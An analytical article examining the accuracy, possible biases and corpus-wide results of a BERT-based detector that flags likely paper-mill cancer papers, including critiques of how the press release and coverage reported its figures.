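Sensitivity depends only on the cases and specificity only on the controls, while accuracy covers both. The detector classified 502 of 551 papers correctly (239 + 263) in the internal test and 5,771 of 6,194 in the external test.

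Across the two tests, the detector missed 433 of 3,370 cases, about one in eight, and wrongly flagged 39 of 3,375 controls, about one in 87. The team had set the threshold to favour specificity, so they expected this kind of imbalance.

A quarter of the missed cases dated from 2014 or 2015, compared with 8% of all test papers. Mills may have used different templates in those years, and more of the training cases came from 2022 than from any other year. But the 8% includes controls as well as cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether the detector was more likely to miss older cases than recent ones.

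The counts also give an F1 score of 0.91 in the internal test and 0.93 in the external one. In the study by Bless and colleagues, BERT's F1 score on paper-mill papers from many disciplines averaged 0.905 over five training runs. Scancar's team had expected templates to stand out more within a single field, but these scores give little evidence of that. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different controls, and because a threshold that favours specificity can lower F1.

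### What the 91% refers to

In the internal test, the detector classified 91% of papers correctly, and more than half of those were genuine papers that it did not flag. Its sensitivity, the share of paper-mill papers it caught, was 87%, so it missed about 13 in every 100. In its press release, QUT used the 91% accuracy figure to describe sensitivity, writing that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time".

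ecancer repeated the mistake by reprinting the release as *New tool exposes scale of fake research flooding cancer science* (2026), and Mathur (2026) misinterpreted the figure in the same way in *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide*, published in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The release also calls the test papers "verified examples", although the team describe their controls as unverified.

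Accuracy is a poor summary of the detector's performance because it depends on the proportion of cases among the papers tested. Half of the test papers were cases, so the accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If only one paper in ten had been a case, the same detector would have had an accuracy of about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 90%.

The proportion of cases in the test set also affects what share of flags are correct. In the internal test, 239 of the 251 flagged papers (95%) were cases, but the team had decided in advance that half the papers tested would be cases. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that when investigators choose the ratio of patients to healthy people, a study of a medical test can't directly measure how often a positive result is right.

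### Papers with the wrong reagents

For a third check, the team ran the detector on 873 cancer papers in which Byrne's research group had previously found errors in the laboratory materials. None of these papers had been in the training or test sets.

Most of the errors concern nucleotide sequences, short strings of DNA or RNA letters like the ones Byrne and Labbé had checked in the knockdown papers. Nobody can tell by looking whether a sequence matches the gene named in the paper. For *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, the group screened more than 11,700 papers with Seek & Blastn, checked 3,423 of them by hand, and found 712 with at least one wrong sequence.

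Two thirds of the 1,535 wrong sequences matched a different gene or stretch of DNA from the one named in the paper. Another 27% should have matched a human sequence but didn't, and 6% were described as controls but matched a human gene. The TPD52L2 sequence that Byrne and Labbé had noticed years earlier appeared as a "non-targeting" control in 31 of 75 faulty knockdown papers.

In *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024) checked papers from two high-impact journals by hand. They found wrong sequences in 18% of 500 *Molecular Cancer* papers and in 40% of 52 *Oncogene* papers selected because they dealt with microRNAs or circular RNAs.

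The remaining papers came from *Misspellings or "miscellings"* (Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues, 2024), which is about cell lines as well as sequences. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing and share. The study found 235 papers that treated names such as BGC-803 and HGC-7901 as separate cell lines, but it found no publication describing how those lines were established. Some papers reported that a genetic profile existed for the cells, but Oste's team couldn't find one.

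The detector flagged 425 of the 567 papers from the Seek & Blastn study (75%), 130 of Oste's 193 (67%) and 75 of Pathmendra's 113 (66%). Overall, it flagged 630 of these 873 papers (72%), compared with about 10% of all cancer papers.

This is useful support because the evidence against these papers is of a different kind. Abstracts don't list nucleotide sequences, so the model can't have detected faulty ones. Abstracts can name cell lines, though, so for some of Oste's papers the two kinds of evidence are less separate than Scancar and colleagues suggest. More than a third of the training controls came from elite journals, so the model might have learned only to associate the style of prestigious journals with genuine papers. If it had, it shouldn't have flagged two thirds of Pathmendra's papers, which came from *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*.

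The 72% isn't a sensitivity, however, because nobody knows how many of the 873 papers came from mills. Pathmendra and colleagues list innocent causes of a wrong sequence, including inexperience, copy-and-paste slips, and reuse of a faulty sequence from another paper. Mix-ups of cell lines are even more ordinary. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, counted 32,755 articles based on misidentified cells. Biologists had known about the problem for decades, and it wasn't confined to countries on the margins of science. The 243 papers that the detector didn't flag could be honest work containing mistakes, or mill papers that it missed.

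The 72% also shouldn't be compared with 10%. Of the 712 papers in the Seek & Blastn study, 436 appeared in *Oncology Reports*, which is published by Spandidos, and the detector flags 38% of all Spandidos cancer papers. The rate is probably higher still for papers about single genes, whether or not their sequences are correct. Some of the 712 also came from searches for papers similar to known suspects. PubMed's similarity search compares titles and abstracts, so those papers were easier for a text classifier to catch. A fairer check would compare the flag rates of gene papers in *Oncology Reports* with and without wrong sequences. Byrne's group has already screened the journal's open-access papers from 2014 to 2018, so much of the material for this exists.

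### New cases, familiar controls

Sensitivity stayed at 87% in the external test. A model that had only memorized Hindawi's papers from 2022 should have missed a much larger share of the experts' cases than of the internal ones, so the test is good evidence about sensitivity.

This test provides much less evidence about specificity, because the new controls came from the same Nordic countries and elite journals as most of the old ones. The individual papers were new to the model, but it had learned in training to treat papers from these sources as genuine.

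Medical researchers have long known that this can make a test look more accurate than it is. Pavlou and colleagues describe studies that compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", which overstates both sensitivity and specificity. They cite a review of 184 studies in which such designs overstated a test's performance threefold, compared with studies that recruited everyone from one group of patients. The choice of patients can matter a great deal even without separate controls. When one team used ultrasound to look for leg clots in every eligible patient who came in, it found 70% of the clots, while more selective studies reported 100%.

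Tests for cancer itself have the same weakness. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer*, a 2026 review, rates 8 of 17 accuracy studies at high risk of bias in how they selected people, nearly always because they compared patients with established cancer to healthy volunteers, who in one study were hospital staff. A blood test that can tell a patient with advanced stomach cancer from a healthy nurse may do worse on people with an ulcer. The detector may likewise do worse on genuine but formulaic gene studies.

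*Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of the language of fraudulent papers, uses stricter controls. It compares 800 fraudulent papers with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, nearly all on the same topics too. Some of the matched papers may be undetected fraud, which is the problem Scancar's team wanted to avoid. But the team could have reported a matched test alongside its own, to give readers a cautious figure as well as a flattering one.

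Another weakness of the internal test is that splitting the data by paper could put papers from the same mill in both the training and test sets. A mill with 40 papers among the cases would have had, on average, 35 in training and tuning and five in the test. The model could then recognize those five from a template it had already learned, which is easier than recognizing papers from an unfamiliar mill. The external test only partly addresses this problem, because the image experts may have listed other papers from the same mills. To test the detector on unfamiliar mills, the team could have kept whole batches of retractions out of training, or trained it on papers up to a certain year and tested it on later ones.

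### How precise the figures are

Scancar and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, on the grounds that they used fixed test sets. That isn't convincing, because the 275 internal controls are still a sample, and another 275 chosen the same way would have given a slightly different result.

The detector correctly cleared 263 of 275 papers in the internal test. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 92.5% to 97.5% for its specificity. A true specificity of 92.5% would produce about 21 wrongly flagged papers among 275, on average, and 97.5% would produce about seven. The observed 12 would be somewhat unusual in either case, but plausible. The test is therefore compatible with false-positive rates from about 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold difference.

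The external test is much larger, and the same method gives a specificity range of 98.7% to 99.4%. This doesn't overlap with the internal range, so the gap between 96% and 99% is unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, the external controls were easier to classify.

One known difference is that about a third of the training controls were from Taiwan or China, while the team mention no Taiwanese papers in the external set. If the Nordic and elite-journal papers had the same error rate in both tests, they would account for only about two of the 12 false positives in the internal test. The other ten would have come from fewer than 90 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, an error rate of more than 10%, even though these papers were highly cited or in elite journals and should have been among the easier ones to clear. The main paper doesn't identify the 12, so this is an inference from the totals,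 but it shows how much specificity can depend on who wrote the controls.

Confidence intervals can't correct for this. They show how much the result might vary with another draw of similar controls, and most cancer papers aren't similar to these controls. The screening depends on the specificity for ordinary papers, including genuine gene studies from little-known hospitals. The team didn't measure this, but it is probably lower than 96%, because such papers share more vocabulary and stock phrasing with the cases than the controls do.

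About 450 ordinary papers would be enough to estimate a specificity near 95% to within two percentage points. Establishing that those papers are genuine would be harder, and might mean asking their authors for the raw data.

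## What textual signals the model may have learned

Scancar and colleagues, who developed the detector, write that the "non-explainability of deep learning models" kept them from directly identifying which features of a text raise its score. Most known cases scored high and most controls scored low. From this they infer that paper mills reuse templates for titles and abstracts, and that the model recognizes them. The inference is reasonable, but the scores could look much the same if the model had learned some other difference between the two groups.

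Publicity about the study made stronger claims. QUT wrote that the team had trained BERT to recognize the subtle textual "fingerprints" of known paper-mill products. The word implies features unique to mill papers, but nobody has shown that the model relies on any. QUT also listed "awkward phrasing" among the habits of paper mills, and a reader could easily mistake this for something the model detects. Barnett was more cautious in the same press release, saying that mills were "most likely" relying on boilerplate templates. The BMJ's editorial, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpted under the title *BMJ: AI for detecting paper mills*, says such methods learn "recurrent linguistic and structural patterns". The QUT model scores each sentence separately, so it can't use the structure of a whole abstract.

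Scancar's team list five things a flag could reflect: real features of mill papers, signs of other misconduct, honest work that mills copied, honest work inspired by mill papers, and mistakes. If a mill took its template from a genuine paper, that paper will fit the template as well as the copies do, so even a model that had learned only templates would flag some honest research.

### Evidence for templates

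The most common terms in the titles of the cases include microRNAs, long non-coding RNAs and lung cancer. These terms name the subjects of the papers, so they are little evidence of templates, the wording that stays the same while the gene and the cancer change.

*The landscape of biomedical research* describes 25 unretracted papers picked at random from a small area of its map with an especially high share of retractions. Their titles were variations on "MicroRNA-X does Y by targeting Z in osteosarcoma", and their structures and figures were also similar. But 24 of the 25 had authors at Chinese hospitals, and osteosarcoma is a narrow subject. A classifier trained on papers like these could label them correctly by learning any one of three things: the template, the subject or the authors' way of writing English.

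In a supplement, Scancar and colleagues present three retracted papers that the model correctly gave a high probability. These examples show what a typical case looks like, but finding out why the model scored them highly would also require changing their wording and checking whether the scores changed.

Bless and colleagues compared how often words and short phrases appeared in retracted papers and in highly cited ones, and kept the differences that were unlikely to be due to chance. In computer science, "becoming more and more" and "developed rapidly" were more common in the retracted papers, as were "vigorously" and "scientifically" in the social sciences. Cautious words, such as "ideally" and "likely", were more common in the highly cited papers.

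These expressions have little to do with a paper's subject, so they suggest a writing style, but it's less clear whose style it is. An honest author writing in a second language could easily produce "becoming more and more". Bless and colleagues warn that their classifier may be biased against non-native English speakers, and that cheap translation and rewriting services could make honest papers resemble fraudulent ones.

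Their list for the physical sciences also includes "erefore", which is probably "therefore" after a faulty conversion from PDF. Perhaps a publisher with many retractions used a typeface that the software couldn't read properly. The error helps to predict which papers were retracted, but it has nothing to do with how they were written. Scancar's team took their abstracts from PubMed, so this particular error shouldn't affect the detector.

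Bless and colleagues' other main finding, that retracted papers are repetitive, probably matters less for the detector, which reads only one sentence at a time. In a random pair of one retracted and one highly cited text, the retracted text has the more varied nouns about 33% of the time. For single sentences, the figure is 46%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Their simplest model more strongly supports the idea that mill papers have their own style. It records only which words occur in a text, and it generally performed best using verbs and adverbs, without the nouns that name a paper's subject. This method reached an F1 score of 0.854 on paper-mill articles, not far below BERT's 0.905. But the controls were still highly cited papers, whose authors may simply have written better English.

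In *Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, Whamond, Barnett and Byrne partly addressed this problem. They compared 22 retracted mill papers from eight high-impact cancer journals with 50 other papers from the same journals and 50 from journals without such retractions. In the mill papers, a larger share of discussion sentences gave background and cited new references, as an introduction would. The sample is small, and the detector doesn't use discussion sections, but the result suggests that mill papers have recognizable patterns even when the comparison papers come from the same journals.

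### Other differences the model could have used

Subject matter is the most obvious alternative to templates, because the team don't report matching the cases and controls by subject.

The name of a cell line can be a clue to several things about a paper. Scancar and colleagues cite research on misidentified cell lines, in which gastric cancer accounted for 25% of the lines and liver cancer for 15%. Some of these lines, such as BGC-823 and BEL-7402, appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. A mention of BGC-823 in an abstract indicates the type of cancer, the authors' probable country and a possible problem with the cells. The model could learn that the name predicts the label without distinguishing between these reasons. Gastric and liver cancer are also common in China, so honest Chinese researchers have good reason to study them.

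Subject matter alone can't explain which papers the detector flags. It left 142 of the 567 papers from the Seek & Blastn study unflagged, although that study covered only human gene research.

The team added Chinese and Taiwanese controls to stop the model from relying on Chinese authors' English, but these were elite or highly cited papers, and many had probably been well edited. Documented mill papers mostly come from a different setting. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* covers 204 retracted articles, 186 of which had authors at Chinese hospitals. A doctor at one of these hospitals who honestly reports real experiments may use many of the same expressions as a mill's writer. If the model associates such English with fraud, this could explain part of the 36% flag rate among Chinese cancer papers.

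The team deliberately chose prestigious controls, so they did not try to remove differences in prestige. However, they picked the Nordic controls at random from all Nordic cancer research, so many must have appeared in ordinary journals. The detector cleared 99% of the controls in the external test, which included more papers of this kind, so publication in an ordinary journal evidently isn't enough for a paper to be flagged. Polished English may still lower a paper's score, which would help any mill that pays for good editing.

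The model may also have learned to recognize when a paper was written. Most of the training cases date from 2013 to 2023, while the controls come from a cancer corpus that begins in 1999, and the team don't report matching the two groups by year. A term that became common only in the 2010s, such as "long non-coding RNA", could therefore help the model simply because it indicates a paper's age. The team accept that the dates of the training cases may be why the model flags so few papers from before 2010.

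Bless and colleagues matched their controls by year and field, and BERT still did well, which suggests it doesn't need the date or the general field. But their fields are as broad as computer science, so the two groups of papers could still differ widely in topic.

### What the detector's errors show

The team answers the concern about Chinese English mainly by pointing to the cases the detector missed. In the two tests combined, 90% of the 433 missed cases had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all test papers. Scancar and colleagues conclude that this overrepresentation "does not indicate systematic over-flagging".

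This comparison uses the wrong denominator. Only cases can be missed, so the 90% should be compared with the share of cases that were Chinese. The 47% also includes the controls, which made up half of the test papers and were nearly all from other countries.

The main paper doesn't say how many of the cases were Chinese, but most of them almost certainly were. Of the 6,745 test papers, 47%, or about 3,170, were Chinese. If none of the controls had been Chinese, 3,170 of the 3,370 cases would have been, or 94%. The controls did include a few Chinese papers, but even if there were 200, which is probably too many, 2,970 of the cases would have been Chinese, or 88%.

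If the detector had missed cases at random, 88% to 94% of the missed cases would have been Chinese. The reported 90% is therefore what one would expect if country did not affect which cases it missed. The detector missed 12% or 13% of the Chinese cases and between 11% and 22% of the others. It may even have been better at catching Chinese cases, the opposite of what the team's comparison seems to show.

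The detector left about 390 Chinese mill papers unflagged, so it doesn't flag everything written in Chinese authors' English. But the score is an average, so a paper's English can raise its score without pushing it over the threshold. The same effect might push an honest paper over the threshold if it was already close.

The same problem affects the team's other comparisons. Because cases were half of the test papers, a category's share of the cases can be at most twice its share of all test papers. The last column below gives this limit.

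| Category | Share of missed cases | Share of all test papers | Highest possible share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author in China | 90% | 47% | 94% |
| Published in 2014 | 12% | 3% | 6% |
| Published in 2015 | 13% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapamycin Press | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| John Wiley and Sons | 14% | 12% | 24% |
| Gastric cancer | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Liver cancer | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| Colorectal cancer | 12% | 8% | 16% |
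| Lung cancer | 12% | 8% | 16% |

The results for the four cancers and for Wiley could be entirely due to the denominator, and rounding could explain the small difference for Rapamycin Press. The denominator cannot explain the result for 2014 and 2015. Even if every test paper from those two years was a case, the detector missed about 20% of them, compared with at most 12% of the cases from other years. This could mean that the model learned the templates of a particular period, or that it learned the period's vocabulary.

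Epidemiology papers were also slightly overrepresented among the missed cases. The denominator probably makes this effect look smaller than it is, because the Nordic controls likely include many epidemiology papers and the cases very few. If so, the detector is worse at catching mill papers on subjects that mills seldom choose. The model may be relying on a paper's subject, or it may have had too few examples to learn the templates that mills use for epidemiology.

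False positives would be more informative about bias, because they are controls that the detector wrongly flagged. The team say they would be concerned if any country were overrepresented among them. They consider the 39 false positives too few for finding general patterns, yet they also cite the small number as evidence against bias.

The number is small partly because the tests contained so few Chinese controls. If the internal test had the same mix of controls as the whole set, about 13 of its 275 controls were Chinese, all from elite journals. The external test may have added others from those journals, but it added no ordinary Chinese papers. If the detector wrongly flagged one in ten of those 13, it would produce one or two Chinese false positives, too few to stand out among 39.

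The difference in specificity between the two tests suggests that about ten of the 39 false positives were Taiwanese or Chinese papers from the internal test. Those papers made up less than 3% of all the controls but would account for about a quarter of the false positives, which hints at the pattern the team said would worry them. The team could confirm or refute this by publishing the countries of the 39 papers.

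### Tests that could separate the signals

Nobody can read the learned features off the detector's 110 million parameters, but its design makes a partial explanation easy, so "non-explainability" overstates the difficulty. A paper's score is the plain average of its sentence scores, so the developers already know how much each sentence contributed. They could publish the highest-scoring sentences from the flagged papers. Stock phrases that recur with different genes would support the template explanation, but it would be weakened if many of the sentences were ordinary remarks about gastric cancer.

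Other methods work within a sentence. One of them, integrated gradients (2017), moves from a blank input to the real sentence in small steps and adds up how much each token changes the score. *MIL-BERT* (2026) uses it to examine a BERT-based classifier for long texts, after picking out the passages that contribute most to the decision.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine detectors of AI-written text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal numbers into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then describes each feature in words. For one fine-tuned detector, the features that pointed most strongly to AI included frequent use of "the", the physical reactions of characters in stories, and instructions in manuals. The last two reflect the type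 of text more than who wrote it, which would suggest that the detector might fail on other types. A similar list for the cancer detector could include "names a microRNA" or "leaves out an article before a noun", and readers could judge whether these are signs of fraud.

These methods show what the model responds to, but not always how much the score depends on it. The developers could test this more directly by masking, which means replacing the names of genes, cancers and cell lines with neutral words and running the detector again. A mill's template stays the same when the gene or cancer changes, so a model that had learned templates should give nearly the same score after "gastric cancer" is changed to "breast cancer". A large drop would suggest that it relies on the subject. They could also ask an editor to improve the English of some flagged abstracts without changing the science, and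 see how far the scores fell.

Masking a clue makes the text look odd, which could itself affect the score, and may leave closely related clues in place. Retraining the model without the clue would also help. Fletcher and Stevenson ran similar ablation studies on their simpler classifiers to measure how much each feature contributed.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on the detector, but they can study the labelled papers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a popular collection of fake news using simple classifiers that give each word or short phrase a single weight. It then deletes the words with the largest weights to see how far performance falls.

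*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) goes further by testing a classifier that uses 27 measurements, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency, instead of the words themselves. On three sets of scientific texts, four formatting features, including line breaks and curly quotation marks, were enough to separate AI-written from human text almost perfectly. The AUC was between 0.943 and 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If similar features also worked on the cancer abstracts after the team cleaned them, the detector's test results would be hard to interpret.

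To test how much the model relies on differences in journal, year and subject, the team could retrain it with controls that match the cases on all three, down to narrow subjects such as microRNAs in gastric cancer. Some of these controls would be undetected mill papers. If 10% were, even a perfect detector would appear to have a specificity of only 90%. A fall in accuracy from 91% to 85% might therefore mean very little, but a fall to 60% would mean that the model had mostly learned to recognise subject and journal.

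Settling the question about Chinese authors would also require honest papers by ordinary Chinese researchers. The best test would compare verified gene studies from Chinese hospitals with verified gene studies on the same subjects from countries such as Italy or Poland, published in similar journals. If the detector wrongly flagged 15% of the first group and 5% of the second, about 140 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

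## Running the detector across 2.6 million cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues ran the finished detector on their whole cancer corpus, which had also supplied the cases and controls. They had built the corpus by downloading all of PubMed in March 2025 and filtering the records in several steps.

| Step | Papers left |
| --- | --- |
| Download PubMed | More than 38 million |
| Remove abstracts that are missing, unfinished, not in English or of unusual length | 24.8 million |
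| Keep papers from 1999 to 2024 and remove duplicates | 20.2 million |
| Keep only ordinary journal articles | 17.4 million |
| Keep papers with a cancer keyword in the title or abstract | 2,647,471 |

The final corpus came from 11,632 journals.

### Filtering the abstracts

The team took their text filters from *The landscape of biomedical research*, which mapped abstracts by similarity. That study started with 33.4 million records, of which 10.8 million had no abstract and 4.7 million were not in English. Records of these two kinds were probably most of what the cancer team filtered out at this step.

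The mapmakers also removed abstracts that didn't end with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Their language model, a relative of BERT, had grouped these unfinished texts together regardless of subject. They deleted section headings such as "Methods" too. If Scancar's team did the same, the detector can't have used those headings to recognize a journal.

In the BMJ paper, Scancar and colleagues write that they removed abstracts of fewer than 250 or more than 4,000 tokens, which made up less than 1%. "Tokens" is probably a mistake for "characters", because the mapmakers used the same two limits but counted "symbols", meaning characters.

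A minimum of 250 tokens would be about 150 to 200 words. The statistics website Quantifying Health measured 61,429 papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that 90% of the abstracts had between 163 and 416 words. If the other 10% were split evenly between shorter and longer abstracts, about 5% had fewer than 163 words, so this minimum would probably have removed several percent of papers. A maximum of 4,000 tokens would have removed almost none, because about 98% of abstracts have fewer than 512.

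Limits of 250 and 4,000 characters, or roughly 40 and 600 words, make more sense. They removed 0.3 million of the mapmakers' 33.4 million records, or 0.9%, which agrees with the cancer team's "<1%". The cancer team therefore probably counted characters too, which matters to anyone who wants to rebuild the corpus. If so, the corpus includes some abstracts of only two or three sentences, where a single high-scoring sentence can decide whether the detector flags the paper.

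### What counts as a cancer paper

To find the cancer papers, the team searched titles and abstracts for 39 keywords, including "cancer", "carcinoma", "leukemia", "chemotherapy" and "tumor", with both British and American spellings. They used substring matching, which finds a keyword inside a longer word. "Osteosarcoma", a bone cancer, isn't on the list, but the search finds it because it contains "sarcoma".

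Keyword matching misses few cancer papers but also picks up papers on other subjects. Researchers studying arthritis or sepsis, for example, often measure tumor necrosis factor, a protein involved in inflammation, and any abstract that names it contains "tumor". A paper that calls obesity a risk factor for "heart disease and cancer" also matches, even if the rest is about heart disease. About 15% of the 17.4 million journal articles matched at least one keyword.

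Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus probably contains some papers that aren't about cancer, but they don't estimate how many. It's also unclear whether these papers raise or lower the flag rate. Surveys of heart patients would rarely resemble a mill's gene study, so they would lower it, but a formulaic paper on a gene that reduces tumor necrosis factor in arthritic rats could easily raise it.

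### Reviews and clinical trials

The corpus leaves out literature reviews and clinical trials, which the team expected to follow different templates. The 9.87% figure therefore doesn't cover the papers that most directly affect how doctors treat patients.

The exclusion could also distort comparisons. Genuine trial reports probably don't look much like the training cases, so including them would have lowered the flag rate, especially where trials are common. Suppose a journal published 100 laboratory papers, 12 of them flagged, and 50 trials, none flagged. Its flag rate would be 12% without the trials and 8% with them. Prestigious medical journals, treatment research, and countries that run many trials may therefore have somewhat higher flag rates in this study than they would if it had included all their cancer papers.

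The team also removed retraction notices, corrections and expressions of concern, but they kept the 3,853 papers they had used for training and tuning, which they considered too few to affect the conclusions. Of these, 1,926 were cases and the rest were controls. Even if the detector flagged every case and no controls, removing all 3,853 papers would lower the overall rate only from 9.87% to 9.81%. The effect could be larger for a small publisher with many retractions.

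### One paper in ten

The detector flagged 261,245 of the 2,647,471 papers, or 9.87% (95% confidence interval 9.83% to 9.90%). The team calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from the corpus, each as large as the corpus itself, and worked out the flag rate in each. A sample could include the same paper more than once.

The interval is narrow because the corpus is large. It accounts only for sampling error, so it would be about as narrow if half the flags were wrong. A different threshold or a retrained model could change the rate by far more than a few hundredths of a percentage point.

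### The rise from 1999 to 2022

The detector flagged around 1% of each year's cancer papers in the early 2000s. By the early 2020s it flagged more than 15%, or 26,457 of 171,656 papers. That increase is equivalent to the share doubling roughly every five years.

The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022. QUT puts that year's share at "over 16 per cent", slightly more than the 15.4% calculated from the counts above. Scancar and colleagues don't say which year those counts are from, so the two figures may be for different years.

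From 1999 to 2022, the yearly number of flagged papers roughly followed an exponential curve, meaning it grew by a similar percentage each year. The fit had an R² of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. Some of that growth reflects the growth of cancer research, so the share of papers flagged is the better measure of change.

The team think the trend supports the detector because it matches what investigators know about the growth of paper mills. But they caution that the low rates before 2010 may reflect the dates of the training cases rather than a near absence of mill-like papers. The detector could have missed a mill that used different templates in 2005. If it missed such papers, the real increase was smaller than it looks.

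The same caution applies to the peak. Both the Retraction Watch cases and the detector's flags were most numerous in 2022. Perhaps this is because mills were busiest then, but a model trained on many papers from 2022 may also be especially good at recognizing papers from that year.

China's growing share of research may also have contributed. Over the whole period, the detector flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of the others. If those two rates had never changed, an increase in China's share of cancer papers from 5% to 30% would alone have raised the overall rate from 5.5% to 13.4%. This can't be the full explanation, because the overall rate in the early 2000s was about 1%, below even the 3.9% for other countries, so the rate must have risen within at least one of the two groups. A chart of yearly rates for China and for other countries would show how much each contributed, but the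 main paper doesn't include one.

### Why the curve flattened

The number of flagged papers fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Publishers and researchers may have begun to fight back successfully against paper mills.
- Mills may have switched to new templates after the rise of generative AI, so that the detector recognizes fewer of their papers.
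- PubMed lists some papers late, so its records for the latest years may have been incomplete in March 2025.

Late listing in PubMed could explain a fall in the number of flagged papers. It also reduces the total number of papers, so it would lower the flagged share only if PubMed was slower to add flagged papers than others. Wikipedia's *Research paper mill* gives the share for 2024 as 14.4%. If that figure and QUT's are both right, the share fell by nearly two percentage points in two years.

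The mass retractions at Hindawi in 2023 are some evidence for the first explanation. AI may also have lowered the flag rate in a way unrelated to mills. Many honest scientists began using chatbots to improve their English in 2023, so if the detector was partly responding to the English of Chinese authors, it would have flagged fewer honest papers.

Flag rates by publisher and year could help separate these explanations. If stricter checks caused the fall, it should be concentrated at the publishers that introduced them, while a change in how authors write would probably affect most publishers at about the same time.

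### Flag rates by country

The team assigned each paper to the country of its first author's institution. A paper with a Chinese first author and five American co-authors therefore counts as Chinese. The assigned country is where the first author works, which may not be where a mill operates, because mills sell to customers abroad.

| Country | Flagged papers | Cancer papers | Flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
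| China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 10,308 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 14,618 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 6,578 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 6,615 | 13% |
| All papers except China's | 83,338 | 2,149,799 | 3.9% |

The last row comes from subtracting China's papers from the totals, so it also includes any papers whose country the team couldn't identify. China produced 19% of the cancer papers and 68% of the flagged ones. The United States had the second-highest number of flagged papers, 10,511, but they were only 2% of its cancer papers. The team ranked only the 25 countries with the most flagged papers, so a country with few cancer papers could have a higher rate than Iran without appearing.

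Wikipedia lists rates for all 25 countries, and they match the BMJ paper's wherever the two overlap. The United Kingdom has the lowest rate, at 0.9%, followed by France at 1.2%. These rates include false alarms, so the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of British papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of the controls in the internal test, so its error rate on genuine papers evidently depends a good deal on which papers it checks.

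Scancar's team had chosen Taiwan as a source of genuine papers, yet the detector flagged 9.2% of Taiwanese papers, about ten times the British rate. Taiwan may have many unretracted mill papers, which would make it a riskier source of controls than it seemed. Or the detector may often flag honest Taiwanese research, even after training on 600 highly cited examples of it.

Language alone probably doesn't explain the Taiwanese rate. South Korea's rate is nearly as high, at 8.2%, and its scientists don't speak Mandarin. Researchers in both places may publish many gene studies, or many papers on cancers that are common in East Asia. But liver and gastric cancer are common in Japan too, and Japan's rate is only 4.2%. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to read a random sample of the flagged Taiwanese papers and ideally check their data.

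### Flag rates by publisher

Among the 25 publishers with the most flagged papers, six had flag rates of about 30% or more.

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Cancer papers | Flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 4,199 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 2,776 | 45% |
| E-Century Publishing | 4,620 | 10,510 | 44% |
| Spandidos Publications | 19,043 | 49,796 | 38% |
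| Ivyspring International | 3,065 | 10,069 | 30% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 10,302 | 30% |

Verduci's and International Scientific Literature's figures each come from a single journal: the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences* and *Medical Science Monitor*.

The largest publishers had lower rates, around 10%, but far more flagged papers. Springer Nature had 40,293, Elsevier 39,753 and Wiley 28,330, spread over more than 500 journals. Together they published 41% of all the flagged papers. Closing the journals with the highest rates would therefore leave most of the flagged papers untouched.

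Scancar and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found problematic papers at several of the publishers with high rates. The Chinese government had also described some of them as "in conflict with academic rigour". This outside evidence supports the findings, but the rates partly depend on where a publisher's authors come from. The average for Chinese papers is 36%, so a publisher whose authors are almost all Chinese could come close to Spandidos's 38% even if its papers were only average for China. Verduci's 67% is too high to explain this way, though its journal may also publish unusually many gene studies.

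Training may also have raised some publishers' flag rates. Spandidos was the second most frequent publisher among the Retraction Watch cases, so the model had many examples of mill papers from its journals, which help it find similar ones. A publisher that ignores the problem supplies no such examples, so a low flag rate may partly reflect a reluctance to retract.

### Cancer types and research areas

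The 2.6 million papers were too many to sort by hand, so the team used AI to label each one by cancer type and research area, based on its title, abstract and PubMed subject headings. The main paper doesn't report how often the labels were right.

Gastric cancer had the highest flag rate, at 22% (18,398 of 82,690 papers), followed by bone cancer at 21% (8,458 of 39,433) and liver cancer at 20% (26,730 of 136,719). Most types had rates between 10% and 15%, and breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers had the lowest rates. Lung cancer had the most flagged papers, 28,435.

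The detector flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers, which make up about 7% of all flagged papers. Wikipedia confuses the two shares when it reports that gastric cancer papers "were 22% of flagged papers".

The team suggest that rates are high in gastric and liver cancer partly because both diseases are common in China. They point to misidentified cell lines in both fields, which may be a sign that mills target them. Mills may also have written their early templates for these cancers and kept adapting them.

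The authors' countries alone might explain the rates for gastric and liver cancer. If the detector flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of others, whatever the cancer, the rate for gastric cancer would reach 22% with 58% Chinese papers, and the rate for liver cancer would reach 20% with about half. The main paper doesn't give those shares, but the team must have the data to calculate them. A Chinese share far below 58% for gastric cancer would be better evidence that mills favour the disease.

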